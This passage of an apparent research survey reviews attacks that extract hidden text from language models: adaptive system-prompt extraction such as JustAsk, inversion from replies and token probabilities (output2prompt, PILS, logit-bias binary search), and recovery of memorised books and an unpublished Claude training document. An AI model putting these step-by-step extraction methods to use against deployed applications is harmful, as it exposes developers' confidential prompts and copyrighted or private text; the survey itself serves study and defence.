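A turn is one message and its reply, so a single attempt can take several turns if the strategy uses multiple messages. The longest sequence described in detail took 11 turns against GPT-5.2-Codex. Zheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial developers' investment in safety. Another possibility is that many of the open models had no system prompt to protect.

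JustAsk succeeded on the first attempt with 85% of the models. Another 7% took two or three attempts and 7% took four or more. The consistency score compares several texts, so either an attempt can include several requests or these counts leave out the requests used for checking.

### Whether adapting the request helps

If 85% of models revealed their system prompts on the first attempt, the selection rule had no earlier results from those models to use, so it could have helped with only about six of the 41. To measure how much the rule helps, researchers need to compare it with the same strategies tried in a random or fixed order.

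Zheng and colleagues ran the random comparison on Claude Sonnet 4. They allowed three, five or ten attempts and recorded the highest embedding similarity to the true prompt:

| Method | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no strategies | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| One strategy throughout | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Random choice of strategy | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
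| JustAsk's selection rule | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

The plain request did best with three attempts. JustAsk led random choice by 0.11 with five attempts but by only 0.02 with ten. The results suggest that varying the strategy helps, since both methods that did so eventually overtook the others.

The evidence for the selection rule is weaker. It comes from one target model, and Zheng and colleagues give no range of results over repeated runs. JustAsk's score after five attempts matches, to three decimal places, the score random choice reached after ten, so both may have found the same productive strategy. If only one of the 28 strategies could produce that score, random choice would find it within five attempts about 17% of the time and within ten about 30% of the time. Which method found it first in a single run of each would then be weak evidence of which was better.

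This experiment also has no comparison with a fixed order, such as trying the strategies that worked best on other models first. That comparison would be a harder test than random choice, because an attacker with any experience would probably start that way.

The closest thing to it is a comparison with Raccoon, a catalogue of hand-written requests that other researchers had published in 2024. With three attempts per model and a known prompt, the methods scored as follows:

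| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 | 0.837 |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 | 0.762 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that JustAsk's score fell by only 3% between the easiest model and the hardest, compared with 26% for Raccoon. But Raccoon fell further mainly because it started much higher. JustAsk scored clearly below Raccoon on two models, level with it on one and slightly above it on GPT-4o. Three attempts may also be too few for any method to learn much.

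The two methods also split the results on the coding tools, with Raccoon scoring higher on Gemini CLI (0.919 to 0.872) and JustAsk scoring higher on Codex CLI (0.671 to 0.589). Adding Raccoon's requests to JustAsk's strategies raised JustAsk's Gemini CLI score to 0.919 as well, so on that tool, having the right request in the collection mattered at least as much as the rule for choosing one.

Another experiment compared the full JustAsk agent with the same agent working without the strategies or the selection rule, over three runs on each of six models. The full agent did better on five of them, and its average gain across all six was 10.6%. The largest gain was on Llama 4 Scout, from 0.73 to 0.92, but on several other models the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The unguided agent could still see each reply and change its approach, so the experiment measures the combined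 effect of the strategies and the selection rule, not the effect of adaptation alone.

Fixed requests already recover system prompts from most deployed applications. Yang and colleagues took their requests from open-source security communities and did not adapt them to the replies. All but 136 of the 1,200 applications they tested leaked their prompts, and about 52% of those that leaked had instructions against disclosure. An adaptive method could raise the overall success rate only by recovering prompts from some of the remaining 136.

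## Inferring a prompt from ordinary outputs and token probabilities

Because an application follows its system prompt, its ordinary replies depend on that hidden text even if it never recites it. *Inversion* means inferring a prompt from the outputs it produced, usually with a model trained to do this. It can work with harmless questions, so the attacker doesn't need a request that gets past a refusal.

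Nobody can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable every possible prompt is given the replies, so researchers train a second model, the *inverter*, to write the prompt from the replies. They train it on replies collected by giving a model many known prompts. The decoder that Fairoze and colleagues trained to recover protected numbers works in much the same way, but it chooses from a fixed set of values, while an inverter writes free text. The inverter learns which prompts are likely from its training data, so it tends to do worse on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

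Much of this research tries to recover *user prompts*, the messages that other people have sent to a model. For example, someone may have published a model's reply without the question that produced it. User prompts are usually much shorter than system prompts, and results for one kind are weak evidence about the other.

### output2prompt

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, introduced a method called output2prompt that needs only text. (This is Collin Zhang, not the Yiming Zhang who led the earlier work on hand-written requests.) For system prompts, it works like this:

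1. Collect the names and descriptions of about 26,000 real applications from OpenAI's GPT Store, and have GPT-3.5 write a system prompt for each.
2. Put each prompt in GPT-3.5's context and ask the same four ordinary questions, such as what the application could be used for. Each question asks for 16 short items, which gives 64 outputs per prompt.
3. Train T5-base, a small open model with 222 million parameters, to write the system prompt from the 64 outputs. It encodes each output separately before combining them, which saves a lot of memory.
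4. Ask a new application the same four questions and give the outputs to the inverter, which writes one guess.

For user prompts, the researchers trained an inverter on 30,000 prompts and 64 replies to each, sampled from Llama-2 Chat 7B. Each inverter took four hours to train on one GPU.

The table gives results without extra training on the dataset in question. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, and token F1 measures how many tokens they share in any order. Both scores go up to 100.

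| Prompts to recover | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts similar to the training set | 21.1% | 56.8 | 79.5 | 0.97 |
| User prompts from ShareGPT, a site for sharing chats | about 0 | 2.5 | 29.5 | 0.84 |
| System prompts written by GPT-3.5 | not reported | 36.8 | 73.8 | 0.98 |
| Real GPT Store system prompts | not reported | 6.4 | 37.6 | 0.90 |

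The similarity scores make the method look more accurate than it is. In a test on system prompts that averaged 433 tokens, the recovered versions averaged only 204 tokens, but the similarity was 0.97. In addition, GPT-3.5 wrote all the synthetic prompts from the same instructions, so any two of them probably have a fair amount in common.

Zhang and colleagues argue that someone who wants to clone an application doesn't need an exact copy of its prompt. They asked GPT-4o whether each recovered prompt was likely to produce similar outputs to the original. It answered yes for 99% of the synthetic prompts and 65.5% (19) of the real ones, though the test included only 29 real prompts. GPT-4o judged the prompts by reading them, without running them.

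The fixed questions can miss whole sections of a prompt. In an example from the paper, a system prompt tells the model to act as a historical analyst until the user enters the word "CHANGE", and then as a futuristic technologist. An attacker who doesn't know the keyword would recover only the first role.

### Using the target model's own weights

The output2prompt method needs only ordinary black-box access. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger assumption that the attacker has the weights of the underlying model. They point out that companies such as Qwen and DeepSeek publish weights and also run public services on the same models. Their method, Inv²A, does not apply to services whose underlying model is private or unknown.

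Inv²A uses the target model itself to reconstruct a prompt from the model's replies. An encoder based on T5 converts the replies into vectors, and the target model generates text from those vectors as if they were its input. The encoder is trained in two stages, while the target model's weights stay fixed. The first stage trains it to produce similar vectors for different replies to the same prompt, which reduces the effect of random variation between replies. The second rewards it for vectors that lead the target model to write the correct prompt.

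Ye and colleagues tested Inv²A on Llama-2 Chat 7B. For user prompts, they trained on 15,000 examples from each of eight datasets and gave the attacker a single reply. Inv²A recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly, compared with 4.0% for their rerun of output2prompt, and its average similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.77. The rerun did much worse than the original output2prompt experiment, partly because it used one reply instead of 64.

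For synthetic system prompts, the attacker had eight replies to work from. Inv²A scored 0.93 for similarity and 24.3 for BLEU, but recovered only two of 500 prompts exactly (0.4%). The rerun of output2prompt recovered none. Access to the model's weights helped more by reducing the training data needed, as Inv²A matched output2prompt's performance with 20% to 30% of the data.

An attacker with the weights can also calculate how probable a reply is under any prompt, which a black-box attacker has to estimate. Inv²A uses this in an optional step that rewrites an observed reply in several ways, infers a prompt from each version, and keeps the prompt under which the original reply is most probable. In an experiment on user prompts, this step raised exact recovery only from 6.65% to 7.05%.

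### Reading a reply backwards

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, take a different approach, called Previous-Token Prediction. The researchers, at IIT Bombay and Adobe, train an inverter from scratch to predict each token from those after it, instead of from those before it:

1. Start the target model from each token in its vocabulary in turn and let it continue for 256 tokens. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model with about 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, one pass produces about 38 million tokens.
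2. Reverse the order of the tokens in each sequence and train the inverter on the result.
3. Train it a little more on 400 prompts from ShareGPT, with the target model's replies, also in reverse.
4. To recover a prompt, reverse an observed reply and let the inverter continue it. Its output, put back in the normal order, is the guess.

The inverter needs only one reply to the hidden prompt, but training it takes many queries. Recovering exact wording also requires the target's *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. The first step may be difficult with a commercial chat service, which would have to let the attacker start the model from a bare token, without the usual chat formatting.

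On 100 test prompts for Qwen3-0.6B's chat version, the recovered text had an average similarity of 0.86. Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" score of 64.8, which probably includes credit for partial matches. It can't be the percentage of prompts recovered word for word, because a perfect copy has a token F1 of 100, so the average token F1 would then be at least 64.8, and the paper gives it as 63.6. The score therefore isn't comparable with the exact-match rates for the other methods.

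The method scored higher than a rerun of output2prompt on token F1 (63.6 versus 21.0) but slightly lower on similarity (0.86 versus 0.89). When the replies came from Llama-2 Chat 7B, which has a different vocabulary, token F1 fell to 12 but similarity was still 0.84. The prompts used for the extra training were only 25 to 30 tokens long, and the experiments did not cover hidden system prompts.

### Why probabilities reveal more than text

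Suppose an attacker has two candidate prompts. The reply begins with "yes" with probability 0.50 under one and 0.51 under the other. If the service shows the probability, a single reply distinguishes them. If it shows only text, each reply is a random draw from one of two almost identical distributions, and the attacker would need about 23,000 replies on average to go from even odds to odds of 100 to 1.

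The full set of next-token probabilities includes thousands of tokens that the model will almost never output. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether these probabilities preserve details of earlier text. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Far from the changed word, the probabilities of likely tokens were nearly the same, but the full set still differed. Much of the remaining information was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which an attacker who only samples text would hardly ever see.

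Morris and colleagues used 2.33 million prompts to train an inverter, a model that reconstructs a prompt from a language model's output. Its input was the probability Llama-2 assigned to each of its 32,000 tokens as the next token after the prompt. It recovered 26.6% of test prompts exactly from the base version of Llama-2 7B and 23.4% from the chat version. An inverter that instead received one text reply from the chat version recovered none exactly, although its guesses had an average similarity of 0.90 to the original prompts.

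Many text replies can make up for the lack of token probabilities. With 64 replies per prompt, output2prompt scored 21.1% on the chat version, close to the probability inverter, and 41.0% on the base version, where it beat the inverter. Using 256 replies hardly changed its scores on the chat version.

### Finding a hidden probability by binary search

Some services offer a *logit bias*, a setting that lets users raise or lower the raw score of a chosen token to encourage or prevent particular words. Morris and colleagues show that an attacker can also use it to measure probabilities when the service returns only text.

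If the attacker adds a bias b to a token's score at temperature 0, the model will output that token only if b is larger than the gap between the token's original score and the highest one. The attacker therefore learns from each query whether the gap is smaller than b.

Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.5 and the attacker wants to measure one whose probability is 0.001. The gap between their scores is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.001), or about 6.21, but the attacker doesn't know this yet. The search could go as follows:

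| Bias added | Does the token appear? | The gap must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2, then 4 | no each time | above 4 |
| 8 | yes | between 4 and 8 |
| 6 | no | between 6 and 8 |
| 7 | yes | between 6 and 7 |
| 6.5 | yes | between 6 and 6.5 |
| 6.25 | yes | between 6 and 6.25 |
| 6.125 | no | between 6.125 and 6.25 |

After nine queries, the attacker knows that the token is between e^6.125 and e^6.25 times less likely than the top one. If the service reveals the top token's probability, the attacker can calculate that the hidden probability is between 0.00097 and 0.00109. Otherwise, the attacker can measure the gap for every token and calculate the probabilities from the fact that they add up to 1.

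The query selection is fully adaptive, since each answer determines the next bias. Repeatedly halving the range takes six queries to find a gap between 0 and 8, while a fixed list would need 63 different biases for the same precision, because the attacker can't know in advance which biases will be needed. The answers contain no refusals or vague wording to interpret, and at temperature 0 they should be free of sampling noise.

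Each search estimates the probability of one token, not the hidden string itself, and the attacker can run the searches for all tokens in parallel. With 32,000 tokens and nine queries each, measuring one full set of probabilities would take 288,000 queries, and greater precision would take more. The inverter then turns the probabilities into text without further queries. Morris and colleagues tested the search on a simulated service running Llama-2, not on a commercial one.

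### Compressing a sequence of probabilities

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that most of those queries are unnecessary, because a small share of the probabilities determines the rest. Its method is called PILS, for "prompt inversion from logprob sequences", where a logprob is the logarithm of a token probability.

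Just before choosing a token, a model summarises the text so far in a list of D numbers, h. It has a fixed list of D numbers, wᵢ, for each token i, and calculates that token's score by multiplying the two lists together and adding up the results, written wᵢ · h. The logarithm of the probability is this score minus a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting the value for a reference token r removes the constant:

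log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

Each difference is a linear equation in the D unknown numbers in h. D suitable differences, computed from D + 1 probabilities, are enough to determine h, and h determines every other probability. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights wᵢ, because the D differences contain the same information as h and the inverter can learn to use them directly.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of probabilities from 100,277 to about 4,600. They use this reduction to collect probabilities at many points in the reply instead of one, because some parts of a prompt may not be recoverable until later. In one of their examples, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" only once the model's reply reached "fear".

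The table shows results for Llama 2 Chat 7B, with an inverter trained on the first 32 tokens of each reply and tested on the first 64.

| Prompts to recover | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts similar to the training set | 51.1% | 79.4 | 88.9 |
| Requests for code | 60.5% | 85.0 | 93.1 |
| Anthropic HH, a set of chats about helpfulness and harm | 13.0% | 39.3 | 65.7 |
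| Role-playing system prompts | not reported | 7.7 | 38.3 |
| Real GPT Store system prompts | not reported | 10.8 | 34.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from using probabilities from more than one point in the reply. With probabilities from only the first point, a PILS inverter recovered 24.3% of the prompts in the first set exactly, about the same as the earlier probability method. Results were lower on a newer model, Llama 3 Instruct, where the best rate on that set was 32.6%, but the inverter used there was trained on shorter replies.

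System prompts were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models not to reveal them. Part of the reason may be that the inverter was trained mostly on other kinds of prompt. Training it on 50 role-playing system prompts raised its token F1 on other such prompts from 38.3 to 50.7, without any change to the target model.

PILS also depends more on the target model than output2prompt does. A PILS inverter trained on Llama 2 and used on Mistral 7B had a token F1 of 37.7 on the first kind of prompt, compared with 61.0 for output2prompt. Small differences in probability are informative about a prompt, but they also vary from model to model.

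Measuring the probabilities would still take many queries on a service that offers only logit bias. At nine queries for each of 4,600 tokens, one position in the reply would take about 41,000 queries, and 64 positions would take about 2.6 million. Nazir and colleagues used open models, so they could read the probabilities directly. They note that some services have withdrawn logit bias, which makes this way of measuring the probabilities impossible there.

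### Prompts that behave alike

Some prompts are impossible to tell apart, however many replies the attacker collects. Consider two versions of the refund rule from the billing example:

- A: "Never offer refunds above 50 dollars."
- B: "The refund limit is 50 dollars. Do not exceed it."

If the model would give every possible reply with the same probability under A as under B, whatever the user asked, each reply would multiply the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. An attacker who initially thought A was three times as likely as B would still think so after any number of replies. The matching hospital records in Boreale and Pampaloni's example posed the same problem. In a simpler case from Ye and colleagues, "3-1" and "1+1" both produce the reply "2".

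Real prompts with different wording rarely behave identically. The synonym experiment suggests that A and B would produce slightly different probabilities, so an attacker who could see those probabilities might be able to tell which prompt was used. An attacker who sees only text might need tens of thousands of replies to detect the difference. An inverter that receives 64 replies will mostly output whichever wording was more common in its training data.

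Suhail and colleagues gave their inverter a reply about finding out competitors' pricing strategies and sampled seven possible prompts. One matched the original word for word, but the other six were also questions about pricing or competitors. An attacker who saw only the reply couldn't be sure which was the original.

Running each candidate and comparing the replies doesn't settle the question either. Suhail and colleagues did this for their own method, Previous-Token Prediction, and for *reverse prompt engineering*, which repeatedly revises candidate prompts to reproduce an observed reply. The prompts from reverse prompt engineering shared almost no wording with the originals (a BLEU score of 2.4), and their average similarity to the originals was only 0.65. But the replies they produced had a similarity of 0.89 to the original replies, as high as for Previous-Token Prediction.

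Recovering a prompt's meaning is a more realistic goal for inversion than recovering its wording. Inversion can't recover a password or access key that has no effect on ordinary replies. The recovered meaning can also be wrong in important details. Morris and colleagues found that their inverter had difficulty with names. For example, it turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into a similar one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

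### Whether adaptive questions would help

Apart from the search for probabilities, these methods don't use the model's earlier answers under the hidden prompt to choose later questions. Reverse prompt engineering does adapt, but it only tests candidate prompts against a reply it already has, so it gets no new information about the hidden prompt. Its poor results therefore don't show that adaptive questioning would fail.

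Someone trying to recover a user prompt from a published reply can't ask any questions, so they can't adapt their questions to earlier answers. Adaptive questions are more likely to help recover a system prompt. An inverter can propose several plausible prompts, which would give the Twenty Questions methods the list of candidates they need. If half the candidates set a refund limit of 50 dollars and half set it at 100, asking for a refund of 75 dollars would separate them, whereas a fixed request for a self-description might never reveal the limit.

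However, output2prompt learned from answers to the same four questions every time, so an inverter that handles this kind of question would need to be trained on varied questions and given each question along with its answer. It would also need to propose candidate prompts that differ in the details the attacker needs to recover. If no candidate mentioned refunds, for example, the attacker would have no reason to ask about refunds.

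Adaptive questions would do little to find a secret keyword like "CHANGE", because each wrong guess would rule out only one word. Their most likely benefit is recovering more of the application's rules, but testing this would require comparing adaptive and fixed questions with the same inverter and the same number of replies.

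## Recovering text memorised in training

A system prompt can influence almost any reply, but a model usually produces a memorised string only when something in the context triggers it. The most reliable trigger is the text that comes just before the string in the training data, which someone looking for unknown text doesn't have.

### With and without the opening words

*Discoverable extraction*, which includes the standard 50-token test, gives the model the true beginning of a passage and checks whether the model produces the rest. Researchers can run it on thousands of passages, but only because they already have the text.

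In *blind extraction*, the questioner starts with none of the memorised text. Milad Nasr and colleagues did this with ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the requests in that work were unrelated to the passages the model returned, the longest of which was slightly over 4,000 characters. Nasr and colleagues counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used for training, so they needed a reference copy to confirm a passage but not to obtain it. Requests like these give the questioner no control over which passage the model returns.

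*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats discoverable extraction as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and blind extraction as a loose lower bound on what a model has memorised. However, the upper bound can be too low because the standard test checks only one continuation, generated at temperature 0, and misses passages that the model would produce on some other try.

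### How many tries a passage takes

The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of 0.01, its tokens need a typical probability of about 0.91 each. If p is the probability of the passage on one try and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is:

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

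| Probability on each try | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.1431 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |
| 10⁻²¹ | about 3 × 10²¹ |

The first row is a real case from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026). Llama 1 13B was given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 0.1431, and a version with a small error had 0.1477. At temperature 0, the model would produce the version with the error however many times the query was repeated. With ordinary sampling, the exact text appears about one time in seven.

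The questioner still has to recognise the correct passage among the replies. A passage with a probability of 0.01 will appear about three times in 299 tries, among about 296 wrong replies. A questioner who has a copy of the book can find the passage by comparison. Without a copy, they might keep the most frequent reply, but in the *Gatsby* example that would more often be the version with the error.

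### Counting near misses

Counting only exact copies understates how much of a text a model can reproduce, because few readers would care about a very small error. Cooper and colleagues define *near-verbatim risk* as the total probability that the model produces a continuation within a set number of edits of the true one. They mostly allowed up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in a passage of 50.

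Nobody can add up these probabilities one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the original by no more than two replaced tokens. Sampling is also slow. If the near-verbatim risk is 0.01, 299 tries will probably produce one close copy, but measuring the risk accurately takes thousands. The researchers instead adapted *beam search*, which follows several likely continuations at once:

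1. Give the model the 50 true tokens that come before the passage.
2. Extend the text with each of the 40 most likely next tokens, and keep the 20 most probable results.
3. Extend each of those in the same way, again keeping the best 20, until the continuations are 50 tokens long. At the last step, keep all 800.
4. Discard any that need more than five edits to match the true text, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

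The total is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped some close copies. It rarely misses a strongly memorised passage, though, because the tokens of such a passage must be among the model's top choices at almost every step. For a 50-token continuation to reach a probability of 0.001, at most three of its tokens can have a probability of 0.1 or less. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

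For the *Gatsby* passage, the probability of a near-verbatim copy was at least 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text. A questioner who would accept a near-verbatim copy needs three tries for a 95% chance of getting one, compared with 20 for the exact text.

The effect was also large across many passages. The table shows what share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, counted as extractable under each definition.

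| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One continuation at temperature 0 | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training ended, so text did not meet the looser definition simply by being predictable.

With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* passed the 0.001 threshold only when close copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact wording could never appear with the sampling settings used, because sampling drew only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step and the true text included at least one token outside that list. A nearly identical version might still appear often, with differences typically as small as a space after a dash.

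The method needs the model's probabilities at every step, so it measures risk in open models and isn't an attack on a chat service. A close copy is useless if the memorised string is a password.

### Text the weights do not contain

A model's reply depends on its weights, the context and chance. If the weights and context carry no information about a string, neither do the replies, so the channel capacity is zero however the questioner chooses the queries. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* similarly argues that memorised text in a model's output must already be in its parameters, because it could not have come from anywhere else.

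A string can still appear by luck. A model that lists enough six-character codes will eventually list any particular one, but nothing distinguishes the right code from the wrong ones. The questioner's uncertainty about the code is still 35.7 bits, as it would be if a random number generator had produced the list.

The query itself can also supply the information. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), led by the same researcher as the beam-search work, gives two examples. When asked to repeat text in the prompt, a version of OLMo 2 did so equally often for training passages and new ones. The second, less obvious example used a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method worked on both a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and something the basketball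 player Jalen Brunson said at the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended. The model couldn't have memorised Brunson's words, so the search must have built the necessary information into the prompt.

Cooper and colleagues compare training text with similar text that the model can't have seen, to show that information came from the weights. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so prediction alone could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens to complete, the rate for older passages fell to 0.74%, and the model completed only one newer passage, which turned out to contain text from its training data.

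They also made this comparison for whole books, using Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each of four books from the training data with a later book by the same author, and removed quotations of older works from the later book. They used the highest probability the model gave to any remaining passage of the later book as the threshold for the earlier one. These thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so a passage could be much more probable than unseen text by the same author and still be far too improbable to appear in practice.

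By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would appear word for word within 100,000 tries per passage, or at least 18.7% if close copies count. A passage at the threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison and a questioner could obtain it with a realistic number of queries.

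Even the 12.3% figure requires the questioner to have most of the book, because the test gave the model the actual 50 tokens before each passage. The 68.5% figure depends on how well one later book represents unseen text, and its false-positive rate is unknown, unlike that of the Wikipedia test.

Being in the training data was not enough for a book to be memorised. *Killer Instinct* was in the same collection as the other three, but only one of its passages passed the threshold.

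### Using each passage to reach the next

A questioner who has only a book's first sentence can use the model's own output to recover more of the text. The model continues the opening, its reply stays in the context, and the questioner asks it to carry on. This is a simple form of adaptive querying because each new input includes everything the model has produced so far, even if the wording of the request never changes.

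Splitting a text into pieces helps because the questioner can check each piece and ask again for any that are wrong. Without these checks, splitting doesn't make a perfect copy more likely, because the probabilities of the pieces multiply to the probability of getting the whole text right in one run. Suppose a text has 100 pieces and the model gets each one right 90% of the time if everything before it is correct. The model will produce the whole text correctly in a single run about once in 38,000 attempts. If the questioner can recognise each wrong piece and request it again, recovering the whole text takes about 111 requests on average.

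Without a check, errors accumulate. If each piece has a 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 100 pieces is free of errors 37% of the time, and a run of 480 pieces less than 1% of the time. The effect of an error depends on whether the model returns to the true text. If it never did, a run of 480 pieces would on average follow the book for about 20% of its length. If it had a 5% chance of returning at each later piece, the average would be about 84%. A model might recover easily from a missing word, since the surrounding text still matches the book. An invented scene is more serious, because the model then continues a story that the author didn't write.

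### Four commercial models and eleven books

Ahmed and colleagues published the main test of continuation on commercial models in January 2026, using experiments from August and September 2025. They gave each model part of a book's opening and checked whether its reply reproduced at least 60% of the next few words in one unbroken run. If it did, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book, until it refused, signalled the end of the book or reached a limit on the number of requests. They first had to induce two of the four models to comply.

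The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The share recovered includes only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appear in the right order.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
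| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |

Each of these figures comes from one run, using the settings that the researchers had found recovered the most text from that model, so the figures do not rank the models. Changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly changed how much text Gemini 2.5 Pro produced.

*Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. Across the eleven in-copyright books, most experiments recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced only one other in-copyright book, *1984*, almost completely. Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, one of the eleven, failed the opening check on all four models, as did a control novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended.

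A small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 was about 3,700 words.

In most runs, the models reproduced at least part of the first chapter, then often drifted from the true text into coherent but invented text. GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters in a similar scene, but no passage long and close enough to the original to count as recovered. A reader without the book could easily have mistaken this version for the original, and each new request added more invented text to the context.

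Restarting from a sentence in the book removes the errors accumulated in the model's output. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the first sentence of every chapter and repeated requests that it had refused. They recovered more text than before, so the original test had underestimated how much the model had memorised. But this method requires having much more of the book in advance.

All four models have since been replaced, and there appears to be no comparable published test of their successors. When Ahmed and colleagues checked again on 9 December 2025, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

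### Giving the model hints

Going back to a true sentence is one way to correct a model that has drifted. Another is to tell it what it got wrong. Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RECAP*, use a second language model to do this:

1. The second model divides a book into scenes and summarises each one.
2. The target model gets the chapter title, a list of characters, the summary and the scene's first sentence, and tries to recall the passage.
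3. The second model compares the attempt with the real passage. It lists invented events, missing details and mistakes, without quoting the book.
4. The target model tries again with these notes, for up to five rounds or until its score stops improving.

With GPT-4.1, the feedback raised the average ROUGE-L score on copyrighted books from 0.38 to 0.47. Across four model families, the average was 0.46, 78% higher than with the best earlier method. ROUGE-L also counts scattered matching words, so the share of text recovered in long, unbroken passages could be much lower.

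RECAP adapts its requests more thoroughly than simple continuation does, but it only works for someone who already has the book, because the second model needs the real passage to write its notes. An author or developer might use it to find out what a model has memorised.

The notes could also inflate the score by revealing what the model should write. To test this, Duarte and colleagues included five books published after the models' training ended, and report that the notes produced no clear improvement on them. This is good evidence that notes alone can't reconstruct a passage, but it doesn't show that the whole gain on older books came from memory, because notes may be more useful to a model that has partly memorised the scene. Giving the model notes about a different scene in some attempts would help separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of trying again.

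### A training document from Claude Opus 4.5

All of these experiments looked for text that the researchers already had. In late 2025, Richard Weiss recovered a long document from Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not published. In an account quoted in Willison's *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025), Weiss says he asked the model for its system prompt on its release day, and some of the replies included a section called "soul_overview". He was used to Claude models inventing parts of their system prompts, but this section seemed unusually specific. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, he then asked for that section by name and received about 11,000 words, or 14,000 tokens.

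Weiss therefore started with none of the text and used a title from one reply to write the next request. The document described the values and character Anthropic wanted the model to have. It was not part of the system prompt, so the model was reproducing it from its weights.

Weiss generated the reply ten times and found no differences except one missing parenthesis. Gizmodo reports that all ten were identical, but Weiss's own account is the better source. Ten matching replies would mean little at temperature 0, but with ordinary sampling they are strong evidence if each reply contained the full document. Even if every token had a probability of 0.999, the model would produce the same 14,000 tokens less than once in a million tries. Gizmodo also reports that Reddit users obtained matching extracts.

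It is less clear how Weiss combined his runs into a final text. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reports that he used several instances of Claude as a "council" to cross-check their output, but does not explain how he settled disagreements. He could have taken the majority version of each piece and continued from there. This would be the checked form of continuation described earlier, except that each piece would be checked against other runs instead of a copy of the text. Errors shared by most runs would remain.

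Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, then confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model trains on examples of the output its developers want. In the statement that Willison quotes, she added that the extracted versions "aren't always completely accurate" but that most were "pretty faithful". Her statement confirms the text's source and broad accuracy, but not that Weiss had recovered the exact string.

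Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic published the full document in January 2026. It was over 35,000 tokens long, more than twice the length of the text Weiss recovered. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, so it is unclear from the published version how much of the extra text was new and how much the extraction had missed.

### Private text and text that appears rarely

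Results from extracting a famous novel are a poor guide to the risk that a private email could be extracted. Copies and quotations of the novel are common on the web, so the same sentences may appear many times in a model's training data. Anyone trying to extract the novel can also look up its first line to use as a prompt, then check the output against a printed copy.

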